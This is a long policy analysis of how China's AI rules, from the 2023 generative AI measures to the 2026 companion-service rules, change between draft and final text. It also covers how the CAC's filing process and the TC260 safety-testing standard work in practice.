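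The most likely account combines several of these explanations. The economy and the rivalry with the United States gave leaders a reason to want a lighter rule, but they don't explain why particular clauses were cut. Critics and ministries could have told drafters which ones to cut. If the draft was rushed in the spring, that would explain why so much needed correcting. The idea that the strict draft was a deliberate opening bid has the least support, but it is also the hardest to rule out, because officials who bargain this way have no reason to admit it. The most useful missing document is the version that ministries saw before April. If it was already as strict as the published draft and the ministries had accepted it, something changed their minds in the following weeks.

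### Do comments change other Chinese drafts?

Other Chinese texts have softened after businesses objected. Zhang gives two examples besides the rules on data exports. The first draft of the E-Commerce Law had eight detailed provisions on data protection, most of which disappeared after intensive lobbying by technology companies. A 2015 draft of the Foreign Investment Law proposed stricter controls on the offshore structure through which almost all Chinese technology firms had raised foreign capital. The final 2019 law did not mention the structure, and investors took the omission as permission.

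These examples show that large changes happen, but not how often. Zhang chose them to illustrate how lawmakers signal support for business, which explains why all of them favour business. Lobbying is also different from public comment. Zhang cites a 2017 study by Deng and Liu of how the Cybersecurity Law and the E-Commerce Law came about, and describes a process that involves government departments, judges, academics and industry experts as well as legislators. Sheehan found that the drafters of a single AI rule may consult more than a hundred experts, some of whom write parts of it. A company with good contacts therefore has little need to comment publicly, and a change that follows the comment period may have come from a private conversation.

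A proper test would classify every comment on a large number of drafts and compare the clauses that drew objections with those that drew none. Researchers cannot do this for the CAC's AI rules without the comments. They can use objections published elsewhere, such as the seven scholars' proposal, but those come mainly from people whom officials may have consulted anyway.

Industry influence also doesn't always make a rule narrower. In a May 2020 report, Tencent promoted its term "deep synthesis" and showcased useful applications such as AI-written text and image enhancement. The CAC adopted the term and its broad definition, so its rule covered much more than face-swapping. Sheehan suspects the report helped make the rule somewhat milder but broader, though he says officials may already have planned a wide scope.

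### Sheehan's policy funnel

Sheehan proposed a four-layer model, which he calls a policy funnel, to explain where such provisions come from. The top layer is real-world events and conditions, such as a new technology or a scandal, that create demand for a policy and limit what it can cost. The second is Xi Jinping's priorities and Party ideology, which officials use to decide whether an event is a problem and what kind. In the third, the "world of ideas", scholars, journalists, think tanks and company lobbyists argue over remedies. In the fourth, the bureaucracy, agencies turn some of those remedies into binding text. Proposals can move back and forth between layers, and Sheehan found that most of the work on AI rules happened in the last two.

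His best worked example is Article 20 of the 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms, which requires platforms that assign work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest. This has little to do with the CAC's usual concerns. By 2020 China had about six million food delivery riders, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, held 98 percent of the market. Their algorithms set routes, delivery times and pay, and competition shortened delivery times until riders ran red lights to keep up.

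In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation of the riders' deaths and injuries. It drew on years of fieldwork by Chinese sociologists, who had built on American research about algorithms. The article spread across social media, and state media joined the criticism. The riders' situation also clashed with Party doctrine on labour and with Xi's "common prosperity" campaign to narrow the gap between rich and poor. On 7 July 2021 the State Council called on delivery platforms to improve their algorithms. Later that month seven agencies, led by the antitrust authority and the CAC, told platforms to stop using "the strictest algorithm" to set delivery times and adopt a moderate one. In August 2021, less than a year after the article appeared, the CAC put the clause on workers into its draft.

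Advisers who took part in the drafting told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article prompted the clause, which is much stronger evidence than a resemblance between two texts. The clause also affected at least what companies reported. Meituan stated in its public filing that its system calculates four delivery times and uses the longest. But public pressure worked only through some channels, and police detained leaders of riders' strikes during the same period.

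The clause was already in the published draft, so it did not come from the comment period. A forecaster who only compares drafts with final texts would miss the earlier stages. Someone could have followed those stages at the time through public sources, including the article, the sociologists' papers and two government documents in July. For a rule on frontier risks, comparable signs would be an alarming incident or test result, a statement from the leadership that treats it as a security problem, and a concrete testing proposal from experts whom the responsible agency trusts.

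The model is less useful for predicting when a rule will appear or how likely it is. Sheehan built it by working backwards from finished rules, so it includes no cases in which a scandal and a good proposal led nowhere. Without such cases, nobody can say how often an idea that reaches the third layer becomes law. In July 2023, Sheehan himself thought a draft national AI law might appear in late 2023 or 2024, because narrow internet rules had led up to the Cybersecurity Law in a similar way. China still has no national AI law.

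### Lenient rules as signals, and the swing between tight and loose

Sheehan studies how a provision gets into a rule, while Zhang studies what a rule does once published. She concludes that the Interim Measures protect the public very little. For example, they prohibit providers from infringing intellectual property rights but do not define what counts as infringement when a company trains a model. Much of the rest repeats duties from existing laws. In her view, the rule mainly informs people of the government's intentions and coordinates their actions. She takes this idea from the American legal scholar Richard McAdams, who argued that laws can change behaviour independently of any punishment, by conveying information and giving people a common point to organise around.

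Zhang gives three reasons why this matters especially in China. Officials and judges answer to their superiors, so where a law is vague they look for the current policy behind it. A law is also a more credible sign of that policy than a speech, because agencies with conflicting aims had to agree on it. And the government often uses new laws to mobilise the whole bureaucracy for a campaign. On this reading, the clause about "tolerant and cautious" supervision is aimed at investors, but it is also a warning to regulators and courts not to be too strict.

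Zhang's argument would explain why so many duties in the final text are vague, which otherwise looks like poor drafting. It fits some parts of the rule less well, since controls on political content remained strict and Zhang herself describes the security assessment for opinion-shaping services as a licensing requirement. Businesses building tools for factories or banks therefore got a clearer message of support than those planning a public chatbot. She also concedes that an interim rule is a weak commitment. Investors know that the agencies can replace it, so it is less valuable as a long-term signal.

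Even if investors took the July text as an encouraging signal, the agencies may have softened the April version because it was unworkable rather than to send that signal. Evidence that investment rose more in exempted activities than in public chatbots, or that local regulators became more lenient after July, would support Zhang's account of the rule's effects. Only evidence from inside the drafting process could establish that the agencies intended those effects.

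In her book *High Wire* (2024), Zhang also argues that China's regulation of its large technology companies swings between long periods of leniency and sudden crackdowns. She traces the swings to the hierarchy between the leadership and the agencies. While the leadership wants an industry to grow, agencies avoid trouble by doing little, and problems build up. When the leadership changes its mind, every agency hurries to prove its loyalty, and together they go further than anyone planned. Investment then suffers, and the leadership calls for relief.

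China abruptly tightened its regulation of technology companies in late 2020. On 2 November, four financial regulators published draft rules that would require online lenders to provide at least 30 percent of the money for loans they issued jointly with banks. The next day, Ant Group, the world's largest financial technology company, had to suspend its share offering. About a week later, the antitrust authority published draft guidelines for internet platforms. Regulators of banking, data, education and other fields followed with their own measures. By the time the generative AI draft came out for comment in 2023, the economy was weak and the government was trying to repair the damage.

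If Zhang is right, a forecaster can learn a good deal about what will happen to a draft from its date. The April text would be a late product of the strict period, which the agencies then revised in the lenient one. But platform regulation has gone through only one full swing of this size, far too few to estimate how long a phase lasts. The platform crackdown also hurt companies that the leadership had come to distrust, whereas it now regards AI developers as national assets, so the next tightening could be milder or more selective.

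### Fragmented authority

The bargaining explanation belongs to an older line of research. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg used cases from the energy sector to argue in *Policy Making in China* (1988), which Zhang cites, that authority below the top leadership is divided among bodies with different missions. A ministry cannot give orders to another of the same rank, so a project that needs several ministries advances only when they agree or a superior intervenes. Political scientists call this system fragmented authoritarianism. It tends to produce slow decisions and texts that every participant can accept.

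Andrew Mertha later extended the theory with studies of disputes over dams. He argued that more people had come to take part in policymaking, and that journalists, activists and officials from outside the responsible ministry could influence a decision if they framed the issue well. The *Renwu* case fits this pattern closely, since a magazine and a few sociologists affected a rule that an internet regulator wrote.

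This research applies to AI rules with little adjustment, because the same kinds of bodies still negotiate over texts. One difference is the CAC's rank, which comes from a Party commission that Xi chairs. That helps explain how the CAC could publish the April draft in its own name, though it still brought in co-signatories for the final version. A rule on frontier risks would probably need more co-signatories than a content rule did, including bodies that understand pathogens or weapons. Under the theory, this should make the process slower but not necessarily the text weaker, since the antitrust authority added a duty in 2021 and the police or the intelligence service might do the same.

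### Policy experiments under central control

Much writing on China's AI rules calls them experimental, a term with a specific meaning in the study of Chinese politics. The German political scientist Sebastian Heilmann called China's approach to economic reform after 1978 "experimentation under hierarchy". According to *Institutionalized trial and error*, the process starts when local officials try something new, either because they face an urgent problem or because a success would help their careers. A higher-level patron often protects them. If the trial goes well, central leaders extract a "model experience" from it and spread it to other places, which Chinese officials call going "from point to surface". National policy comes last, whereas many governments pass a law first and then carry it out.

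The hierarchy matters as much as the experiments, because the central leadership decides which trials may continue and which become policy. Heilmann (2009) argues in *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty* that combining wide experimentation with long-term priorities is the key to China's ability to adapt. AI policy shows the same combination, since China has aimed since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030 and has repeatedly changed the rules under that goal.

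Heilmann's *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* found that policy experiments promoted learning and growth in sectors where political elites could profit from new private or international business. The experiments largely failed to provide social goods, which would have required active supervision by society and strict enforcement by the central government.

Heilmann and Perry, in *Embracing Uncertainty*, trace this method to the Communist Party's years as a guerrilla force. After the Party lost the cities in the early 1930s, it had to survive in poor rural areas by improvising. Its leaders learned to set broad aims, let people on the spot find the means, and treat every decision as provisional. According to *Mao's Invisible Hand*, the 2011 book in which the chapter appeared, techniques of continual experimentation continued after the revolution and still help China's rulers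 cope with uncertainty.

The CAC's rulemaking resembles this guerrilla style. The agency issues a rule quickly, watches what happens and then adds another. Sheehan thinks this is often intentional, because it lets regulators find out which measures work. But the idea is weak as a forecasting tool, because a regime that treats every decision as provisional might replace the Interim Measures after one year or keep them for ten. The idea is still a reason not to read much into the wording of any one text.

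Later studies suggest that the centre now takes the first step more often. In *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"*, Tsai and Lin examined industrial innovation under Xi and added what they call "nationwide coordinated work". The central authorities publish a document on a reform, local governments write policies in line with it, and their experience goes back to the centre. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* compares two city-level experiments to attract foreign investment and concludes that experimenting used to be a choice but is now an obligation. An official who must experiment has less reason to try something that might fail, so the centre may learn less from the results.

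### What happened when economists measured the experiments

*Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) tests this system using data on more than 600 policy experiments since 1980. An experiment can show how a policy would work nationally only if the government runs it in places that resemble the rest of the country, and under conditions that will still hold later. As Wang and Yang explained in a brief for the Cato Institute, a policy's effects differ from place to place, and ambitious officials may work harder on a trial than anyone would on an ordinary programme.

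The study found that more than 80 percent of the experiments took place in localities that were richer than a representative sample. Much of this bias came from a conflict of interest between levels of government, since taking part in a successful experiment raised a local official's chance of promotion by 22 percent. Local politicians also put extra resources into the trials, which other places did not match when the policy was extended nationwide. The central government did not fully correct for either distortion when it judged the results, so the errors carried over into national policy.

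The study undermines the assumption that a policy has been shown to work if it survived a Chinese pilot. It does not show that experimenting was a mistake, since the alternative might have been to impose untested policies on everyone.

### Which findings apply to interim AI rules

The Interim Measures were not an experiment in Wang and Yang's sense. They applied nationwide from the first day, so there were no cities without the rule for comparison, and the government announced no outcome it would measure. The text changed between April and July in response to argument, before anyone had tried the April version. The 80 percent figure and the link between pilots and promotions therefore have no counterpart here. The 2023 revision is not a successful case of Heilmann's cycle either.

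The clause on supervising AI by category and grade may have taken a route closer to his. The China Project traces the idea to a local measure in Shenzhen, and says the national rule then adopted it. But Chinese regulators had already applied the same approach to data, algorithms and internet platforms, so Shenzhen was not the only possible source. Even if Shenzhen was the source, the national agencies borrowed the phrase before the city had much experience of using it. Tsai and Lin's sequence, in which a central document comes first and feedback follows, describes the AI rules better.

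Wang and Yang's concern about biased evidence applies here, though only by analogy. Regulators learn how a national rule works largely from the companies that comment on it, talk to officials and submit filings. Large companies have more lawyers to do this, and a company trying to get its first chatbot approved will take unusual care. If officials judge the rule by these companies, they may overestimate how well smaller developers can comply, or how careful companies will be once approvals become routine. Nobody has measured whether the CAC makes this mistake.

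Heilmann's finding on social goods is the most relevant to frontier risks. Safe frontier models benefit everyone, while testing and delay burden a few developers that the leadership wants to succeed. Heilmann argues that trial and adjustment works poorly under such conditions unless the central authorities enforce the rules strictly. The comparison is imperfect because a catastrophe would threaten the leadership itself, while a poor local clinic does not. Zhang expects the government to act decisively once the dangers of AI are clear.

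She worries that by then it may be too late, and this exposes a limit of the whole method. Regulators could adjust their rules on delivery algorithms and face-swapping because the harms were visible and, for the country as a whole, survivable. They might get no such warning with a model that helps someone make a pathogen. For that risk, models would have to be tested in a laboratory before release, and regulators would have to rely on the test results instead of public complaints.

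## Do China's other AI rules change in the same way?

Since 2021 the CAC has published drafts and then final texts of at least six AI rules, including the 2023 generative AI rules. The other five followed the 2023 pattern only partly. The agencies usually dropped or loosened the duties that companies would have found hardest to carry out. But they raised the fines in one rule and added fines to another, and in the newest rule they banned a product for children that the draft had allowed with a guardian's consent.

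The five cover recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis, facial recognition, labels on AI-made content, and companion services (chatbots that act as a friend, partner or relative). The CAC published all six drafts in its own name.

| Rule | Draft | Issued | In force | Issuing bodies | Draft to issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 Aug 2021 | 31 Dec 2021 | 1 Mar 2022 | CAC, MIIT, police ministry, market regulator | 126 days (4.1 months) |
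| Deep synthesis | 28 Jan 2022 | 25 Nov 2022 | 10 Jan 2023 | CAC, MIIT, police ministry | 301 days (9.9 months) |
| Generative AI | 11 Apr 2023 | 10 Jul 2023 | 15 Aug 2023 | CAC and six others | 90 days (3.0 months) |
| Facial recognition | 8 Aug 2023 | 13 Mar 2025 | 1 Jun 2025 | CAC, police ministry | 583 days (19.2 months) |
| Labelling of AI content | 14 Sep 2024 | 7 Mar 2025 | 1 Sep 2025 | CAC, MIIT, police ministry, broadcasting regulator | 174 days (5.7 months) |
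| Companion services | 27 Dec 2025 | 10 Apr 2026 | 15 Jul 2026 | CAC, NDRC, MIIT, police ministry, market regulator | 104 days (3.4 months) |

The issue dates are those on the signed documents, which the CAC often publishes some days later. The official order on recommendation algorithms, for example, is dated 31 December 2021, but the CAC released it on 4 January. For deep synthesis, the draft's date comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis* (2022), and the final rules' date comes from the official order.

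### How long a draft takes

The six lags are 90, 104, 126, 174, 301 and 583 days. The median is the midpoint of the third and fourth, (126 + 174) / 2 = 150 days, or 4.9 months at an average of 30.4 days per month. The mean is much higher, at 7.5 months, because the facial recognition rules took 583 days.

The CAC was unusually quick to approve the 2023 generative AI rules internally, taking 13 days after comments closed, compared with 51 for the algorithm rules and 248 for the deep synthesis rules. The companion rules suggest that it can still move quickly. Companies now get more time to prepare. The three rules issued by 2023 took effect 36 to 60 days later, and the three issued since then took effect after 80 to 178 days.

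A dataset of finished rules leaves out stuck or abandoned drafts, which makes the process look faster and more certain than it is. At least one such draft should be counted, the April 2026 rules on digital humans. Tang (2026), in *Digital Human Information Services Regulated*, describes digital humans as virtual figures that simulate human appearance. Digital Policy Alert's *cybersecurity regulation in administrative measures for digital virtual human information services* (2026) lists the draft as in processing since comments closed, and the CAC had not issued a final text by July.

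The outcome of this draft has little effect on the median. With seven cases, the median is the fourth value. If the draft took less than 4.1 months, the median would be 4.1, and if it takes more than 5.7 months or never becomes a rule, the median is 5.7. Untracked drafts are a bigger problem, because an agency can stop working on a text without announcing it.

### What changed in the earlier rules

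The next table uses the four groups from the 2023 comparison for the other five rules, plus a column for new or heavier burdens, which were too common to treat as exceptions. It lists only prominent changes, so an empty cell doesn't mean the wording stayed the same.

| Rule | Narrower scope | Weaker standard of care | Removed deadline or penalty | Unchanged core | New or heavier burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
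| Recommendation algorithms | No ban on biased user tags | Varying what users see becomes optional | No six-month minimum for keeping logs | Filing; option to switch recommendations off; "mainstream" values | Clauses on fake news, monopoly and older users; higher fines |
| Deep synthesis | | | No fine of its own | Labels; real-name checks; duties for app stores | |
| Facial recognition | Research and algorithm training exempt; filing from 100,000 stored faces, up from 10,000 | Alternatives must exist, but need not come first | | Consent; no devices in hotel rooms or changing rooms | |
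| Labelling | | | | Visible labels; hidden labels in file data; checks by platforms | |
| Companion services | Only continuous emotional interaction; fewer limits on training data | Human takeover becomes "necessary measures" | No fixed yearly audit | Filing; user thresholds; two-hour reminder | Ban on virtual partners for minors; new fines |

The algorithm rules fit the 2023 pattern worst. DigiChina's list of changes consists mostly of additions, such as a ban on algorithm-generated fake news and special care for older users. The agencies also raised the range of fines from 5,000–30,000 yuan to 10,000–100,000 yuan. But a comparison with DigiChina's translation of the draft also shows several concessions. The draft required companies to vary what users see and avoid repetition, while the final text only encourages this. Under the draft, users who believed an algorithm had seriously affected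 them had a right to demand an explanation and a remedy. The final text requires the provider to explain and accept liability "according to the law", which gives users less basis for a claim. Companies also got ten working days instead of five to report changes to their filed information.

JURIST's *China prepares to crack down on deepfakes* (2022) reported that the draft deep synthesis rules included fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The final rules omit this range and refer to the penalties in other laws, as the generative AI rules did the following year.

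The facial recognition rules show the clearest parallel with 2023. The final text exempts people who process face data to develop the technology or train algorithms. It also raises the number of stored faces that triggers filing tenfold, and drops the draft's requirement that everyone who uses the technology in a public place must file. Under the draft, companies were to prefer non-biometric methods where these served the same purpose. The final version only forbids them to make facial recognition the sole option, so a gym can keep its face scanner at the door if members can also use a card.

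The labelling rules changed least. They require something engineers can do, and their drafters prepared the technical standard alongside them, which may be why less needed correcting.

### The companion rules of 2026

The companion rules are the best test of the 2023 pattern, because outsiders made predictions about them before the final text came out. The draft addressed a harm that Chinese regulators knew largely from abroad. Families in the United States had sued AI companies over suicides, and Singer and Sheehan (2026) write in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that Chinese policy discussions often cite the case against Character.AI, an American companion service. TC260 had also listed dependence on human-like AI as a risk in the 2025 version of its framework.

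The official draft covered AI that simulates human personality, thinking and communication and engages in emotional interaction with people. Almost any chatbot will do that if an unhappy user brings up a divorce. Singer and Sheehan thought the CAC was unlikely to apply such strict rules to every chatbot. They also called the draft's rule on training data "a prime candidate for being softened or removed entirely". Both predictions came true within two months.

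**Scope.** The final text applies only to services that provide continuous emotional interaction. Article 2 excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research where these involve no such interaction. The rules do not define "continuous", and *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026) notes that providers have had to decide for themselves what counts. TC260 has asked for proposals for a standard. One of its members, the legal scholar Hong Yanqing, has suggested that a conversation should count if it meets any two of three criteria: the system actively recognises emotions, the results affect its answers, and it responds in a structured empathetic style.

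**Training data.** The draft required each user's separate consent before a company could train models on that user's conversations. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reported that nearly all consumer AI products in China used conversations for training by default and let users opt out, as the national standard allowed. It predicted that the draft's rule would make such data almost impossible to obtain. The final Article 16 requires separate consent only for conversation data that is sensitive personal information. This still constrains companion services, because their users talk about their health and sex lives.

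**Human takeover.** Under the draft, a human had to take over the conversation when a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm. A service with millions of users would have needed staff on call at all hours. Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law whom Singer and Sheehan cite, warned that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user had thought private might make things worse. Article 13 of the final version instead requires providers to take "necessary measures", such as offering help, and to promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. The duty also expanded to cover cases where a user faces or has suffered a serious financial loss. Providers must now collect the necessary contact information from users in general, while the draft required it only from minors and older people, at registration.

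The draft let minors use emotional companions if a guardian agreed. The final Article 14 bans virtual relatives, partners and other intimate relationships for everyone under 18, even if a guardian consents. For other companion services, it requires guardian consent only for children under 14. Concordia AI describes child protection as notably stronger, and overall it is, but a 16-year-old may now use a permitted service without a guardian's consent. The final text also drops the right the draft gave guardians to have a minor's chat history deleted. Geopolitechs had objected to this right, citing the case of a 15-year-old who wants to keep conversations that a parent wants to erase.

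The draft prohibited services that imitate an older user's relatives. The final text replaces the ban with provisions for providers to give guidance, display warnings and answer requests for help. China has 323 million people over 60, according to Roeingh, and more than half of them live in homes their children have left. The State Council had called for faster development of companion AI in its "AI+" opinions, so the ban would have closed off a market the government wanted to grow.

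**Assessment and penalties.** The final text keeps the draft's user thresholds. A provider must assess its service and report to the provincial office of the CAC when the service launches, when new technology changes it significantly, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The final text adds the handling of training data to what the assessment must cover. It also adds fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases or refusal to correct a fault, and up to 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. The higher figure is the most that the State Council's 2021 guidance lets a ministry impose in such cases without special approval.

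Some small deletions matter more for frontier AI than for AI companions. The draft required a provider that found major safety risks affecting users to restrict or suspend the service, keep records and report to the authorities. The final Article 24 keeps the first two duties but drops the duty to report. In 2023 the agencies did the reverse, adding a duty to report illegal content. The final text also starts a provider's safety duties at deployment rather than at design. It no longer lists preventing "abuse and loss of control" among the aims of supervision, though in this context the phrase probably meant services getting out of hand, not an AI system escaping its operators.

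The softened rules still had a large effect. Roeingh reports that Alibaba's Qianwen closed its companion feature on 15 July, the day the rules took effect, and that Tencent's Yuanbao had done so two weeks earlier. ByteDance's Doubao, with about 345 million monthly users, gave people three months to move their data to a sister app. Large companies with general-purpose assistants apparently preferred to leave the regulated category.

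### Old tools in new rules

Much of each new rule comes from earlier ones. The algorithm rules created an online registry in which providers file an algorithm's type, its uses and a self-assessment. The deep synthesis rules require deep synthesis providers to file in the same registry, and Han Kun's 2026 survey notes that the companies supplying their technology must file too. The generative AI rules and Article 26 of the companion rules also refer to the registry. The digital human draft would require algorithm filing and security assessments, according to Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services*.

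The triggers for a security assessment date back to the 2018 rule on internet services that can shape opinion or mobilise people. That rule required an assessment when such a service launched, when new technology changed it significantly, or when its user numbers grew markedly. The companion rules repeat these triggers but replace "markedly" with figures. They also apply to services that can't shape public opinion, so a companion app with no forum or sharing function still needs an assessment. Regulators adapted a tool for controlling online speech to address psychological harm, with few changes to its design.

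Labelling requirements developed in a similar way. The algorithm rules required platforms to mark AI-made content that lacked a label. The deep synthesis rules made labelling a general duty for providers, the generative AI rules referred back to them, and the 2025 measures and their mandatory standard set out the technical methods. Under the labelling measures, companies also submit material on their labels when they file an algorithm or undergo an assessment. When the draft rules on AI companions appeared, SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, expected providers to use the existing labelling standard. Article 18 of the final version requires providers to meet the existing labelling duties and to remind users after every two hours of continuous use.

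Even the stricter clauses are often taken from earlier rules. The companion rules' new ban on content that may lead minors to copy unsafe behaviour or pick up bad habits closely follows Article 18 of the algorithm rules. Borrowing saves drafting time, and other agencies have already accepted the wording. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) stresses that the new measures supplement the earlier rules without replacing them, so a companion provider must comply with several sets of rules at once.

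### What tends to soften, hold and harden

Agencies most reliably soften duties that companies would have to meet for every user or every piece of data. These include the 2023 guarantee of true training data, consent for each user's conversations, and the human takeover. Agencies also narrow broad definitions, at least when these would burden research or ordinary business tools. They added a research exemption to the final facial recognition and generative AI rules. Latham & Watkins thinks the companion rules probably don't apply to research and internal use either, because they cover only services to the public.

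The registry, labels and controls on political content remain in place. The companion rules even lengthened the list of forbidden political content, adding incitement to subversion and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own. Providers have less reason to object to these duties because they know them from earlier rules and have already paid for the necessary staff and filters.

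Rules protecting groups with public sympathy often become stricter. Regulators added a clause for older users in 2021 and a ban on virtual partners for children in 2026. But they dropped the ban on imitating older users' relatives, despite public sympathy for older users. Children are easier to protect with bans because China already limits their gaming time and few officials regard virtual partners for teenagers as an industry worth promoting.

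Fines changed in different directions. They rose in the algorithm rules, disappeared from the deep synthesis and generative AI rules, and appeared for the first time in the final companion rules. A forecast based only on 2023 would have been wrong about the companion rules.

The most regular change is that the CAC published all six drafts alone but issued the final texts with other bodies, ranging from one partner for facial recognition to six for generative AI. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because six out of six would still occur about one time in twenty if each draft had only a 61 percent chance of gaining partners (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05). The six cases are also not independent, because the CAC learns from each round and may write later drafts with earlier objections in mind.

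The coding also depends on judgement, and a second reader could reasonably sort several entries differently. For example, the table counts the new terms for minors as hardening, though they loosened the consent rule for older teenagers. The table also counts a deleted adjective and a deleted ban as one entry each, and it doesn't show how strictly officials apply the final wording.

Because the CAC led all six, the pattern may reflect one agency's habits. The AI ethics review measures offer a partial check, since the industry ministry led them. They govern research, which the CAC's rules have tended to exempt. The ministry published its draft in August 2025 and issued the final text with nine other bodies about seven months later, in March 2026. Concordia AI found the two versions largely alike, but the draft had required ethics committees only "where conditions permit", and the final text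 was stricter on this point because it deleted that qualification.

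## What happens to a rule after it is issued?

The final Interim Measures of July 2023 no longer required companies to finish filing before launch, but by the spring of 2024 officials were testing public chatbots before they went online and could hold back any they disliked. Companies that sold AI tools only to businesses faced much lighter regulation.

Much of what outsiders know about the procedure comes from *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Bit Wise read the official documents and interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers had taken companies through filing, but they sometimes contradicted one another, partly because the procedure kept changing.

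### Filing, step by step

Filing is compulsory only for services that can shape opinion or mobilise people, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials may also require it for some products meant only for business customers. If a product only calls a model that has already been filed, its provider just has to register the product with the local CAC office.

Other providers typically file twice. They file first in the algorithm registry, for which Guangzhou's filing guide lists four documents: a signed commitment, an account of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm safety, a self-assessment report and the information to be published. According to Bit Wise, this stage is largely a formality.

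The second, known as large model filing, is much harder. The Interim Measures do not describe it as a separate procedure, and one lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first". The company gives the provincial office of the CAC a self-assessment report, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and test questions. It also opens test accounts so that officials, or agencies working for them, can question the model. If the testers are dissatisfied with the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes several times. The CAC does not publish its questions, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content control to be the top priority.

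The provincial office then passes the application to the national CAC, which publishes the filing number once it accepts the service. In 2024 Bit Wise's sources disagreed on whether provincial offices did their own testing or only forwarded documents, and the practice may have varied by province. After launch, the app must display the model's name and filing number. Companies have used a single online system for generative AI, algorithm and deep synthesis filings since 9 November 2026, according to a CAC notice. The notice does not mention any change to the tests.

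In February 2026 Beijing officials said that one-on-one guidance had cut the average filing time in the city to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Other provinces may be slower. Even two months is a long wait when the rule's text allows a company to launch before filing.

Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Zhang cited lawyers who said many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's findings support Sheehan on public chatbots, while Zhang's description fits the algorithm registry. Later evidence from Shanghai also favours Sheehan, since officials there made websites withdraw AI functions in 2025 for faults that included skipping the security assessment.

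### How many services have passed

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The 133 services filed in September and October included three that run on phones and one companion service. The earlier figures in the table are also official counts, reported in Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

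| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC accepted about 20 filings a month in 2024, 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Officials may have become quicker or more lenient, or companies may simply be launching more products. The number of people using generative AI in China grew by 98 million in the first half of 2026, to more than 700 million, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026).

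A pass rate would help separate these explanations, but the CAC publishes only successful filings. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36kr counted 305 models, of which about 45 percent had filed. Bit Wise warns against counting the rest as failures, since academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 models and may never have meant to release them. A company also cannot formally fail, because it can keep adjusting its model and trying again.

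A few local offices handle much of the filing work. Beijing had 30 percent of all filed models in January 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). Guangdong had 195 by September, nearly a fifth of the total, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *三年增长23倍！一图看懂广东备案大模型“加速度* (2026). A change in how these two offices work would affect a large share of Chinese developers, even if the national rule stayed the same.

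### From one sentence to a bank of test questions

Article 17 of the Interim Measures only requires providers to carry out a security assessment under the relevant state provisions. TC260 turned this into a test that engineers could run. It released a preliminary draft in October 2023, followed by *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document that providers were to follow when they filed. A draft national standard based on it came out in May 2024. The final version, GB/T 45654-2025, came out in April 2025 and took effect that November, more than two years after the Interim Measures. It is only a recommended standard, but according to its introduction, it supports filing and registration.

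In CSET's translation, the standard sets these minimum samples and pass marks:

| Test | Questions the company must prepare | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | – | 4,000 items for each type of data | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | – | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Safety of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
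| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

In the last test, the model has to answer ordinary questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, among other subjects, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive. Companies also need a library of at least 10,000 blocked keywords. They update the library weekly and the question banks monthly.

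An acceptable answer is one that contains none of 31 listed risks, which fall into five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, harmful false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, leaking trade secrets |
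| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harming someone's health, defamation, breach of privacy |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance |

None of the 31 risks on the standard's list is a frontier risk. A tester could include a question about nerve agents under national security, terrorism or harm to health, but the standard does not require one. Loss of control fits nowhere on the list because the test covers a model's written answers to questions, not what it might do as an agent.

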